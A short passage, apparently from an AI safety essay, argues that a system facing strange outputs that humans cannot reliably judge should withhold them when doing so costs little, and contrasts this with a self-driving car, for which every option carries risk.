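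Sometimes nobody can provide a reliable label. Taylor and colleagues note that people may struggle to judge the strange cases that a strong search produces. If the system can withhold such an output without losing much, it should do so without waiting for a judgment. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object at speed can't do this, because braking, swerving and carrying on can all cause an accident.
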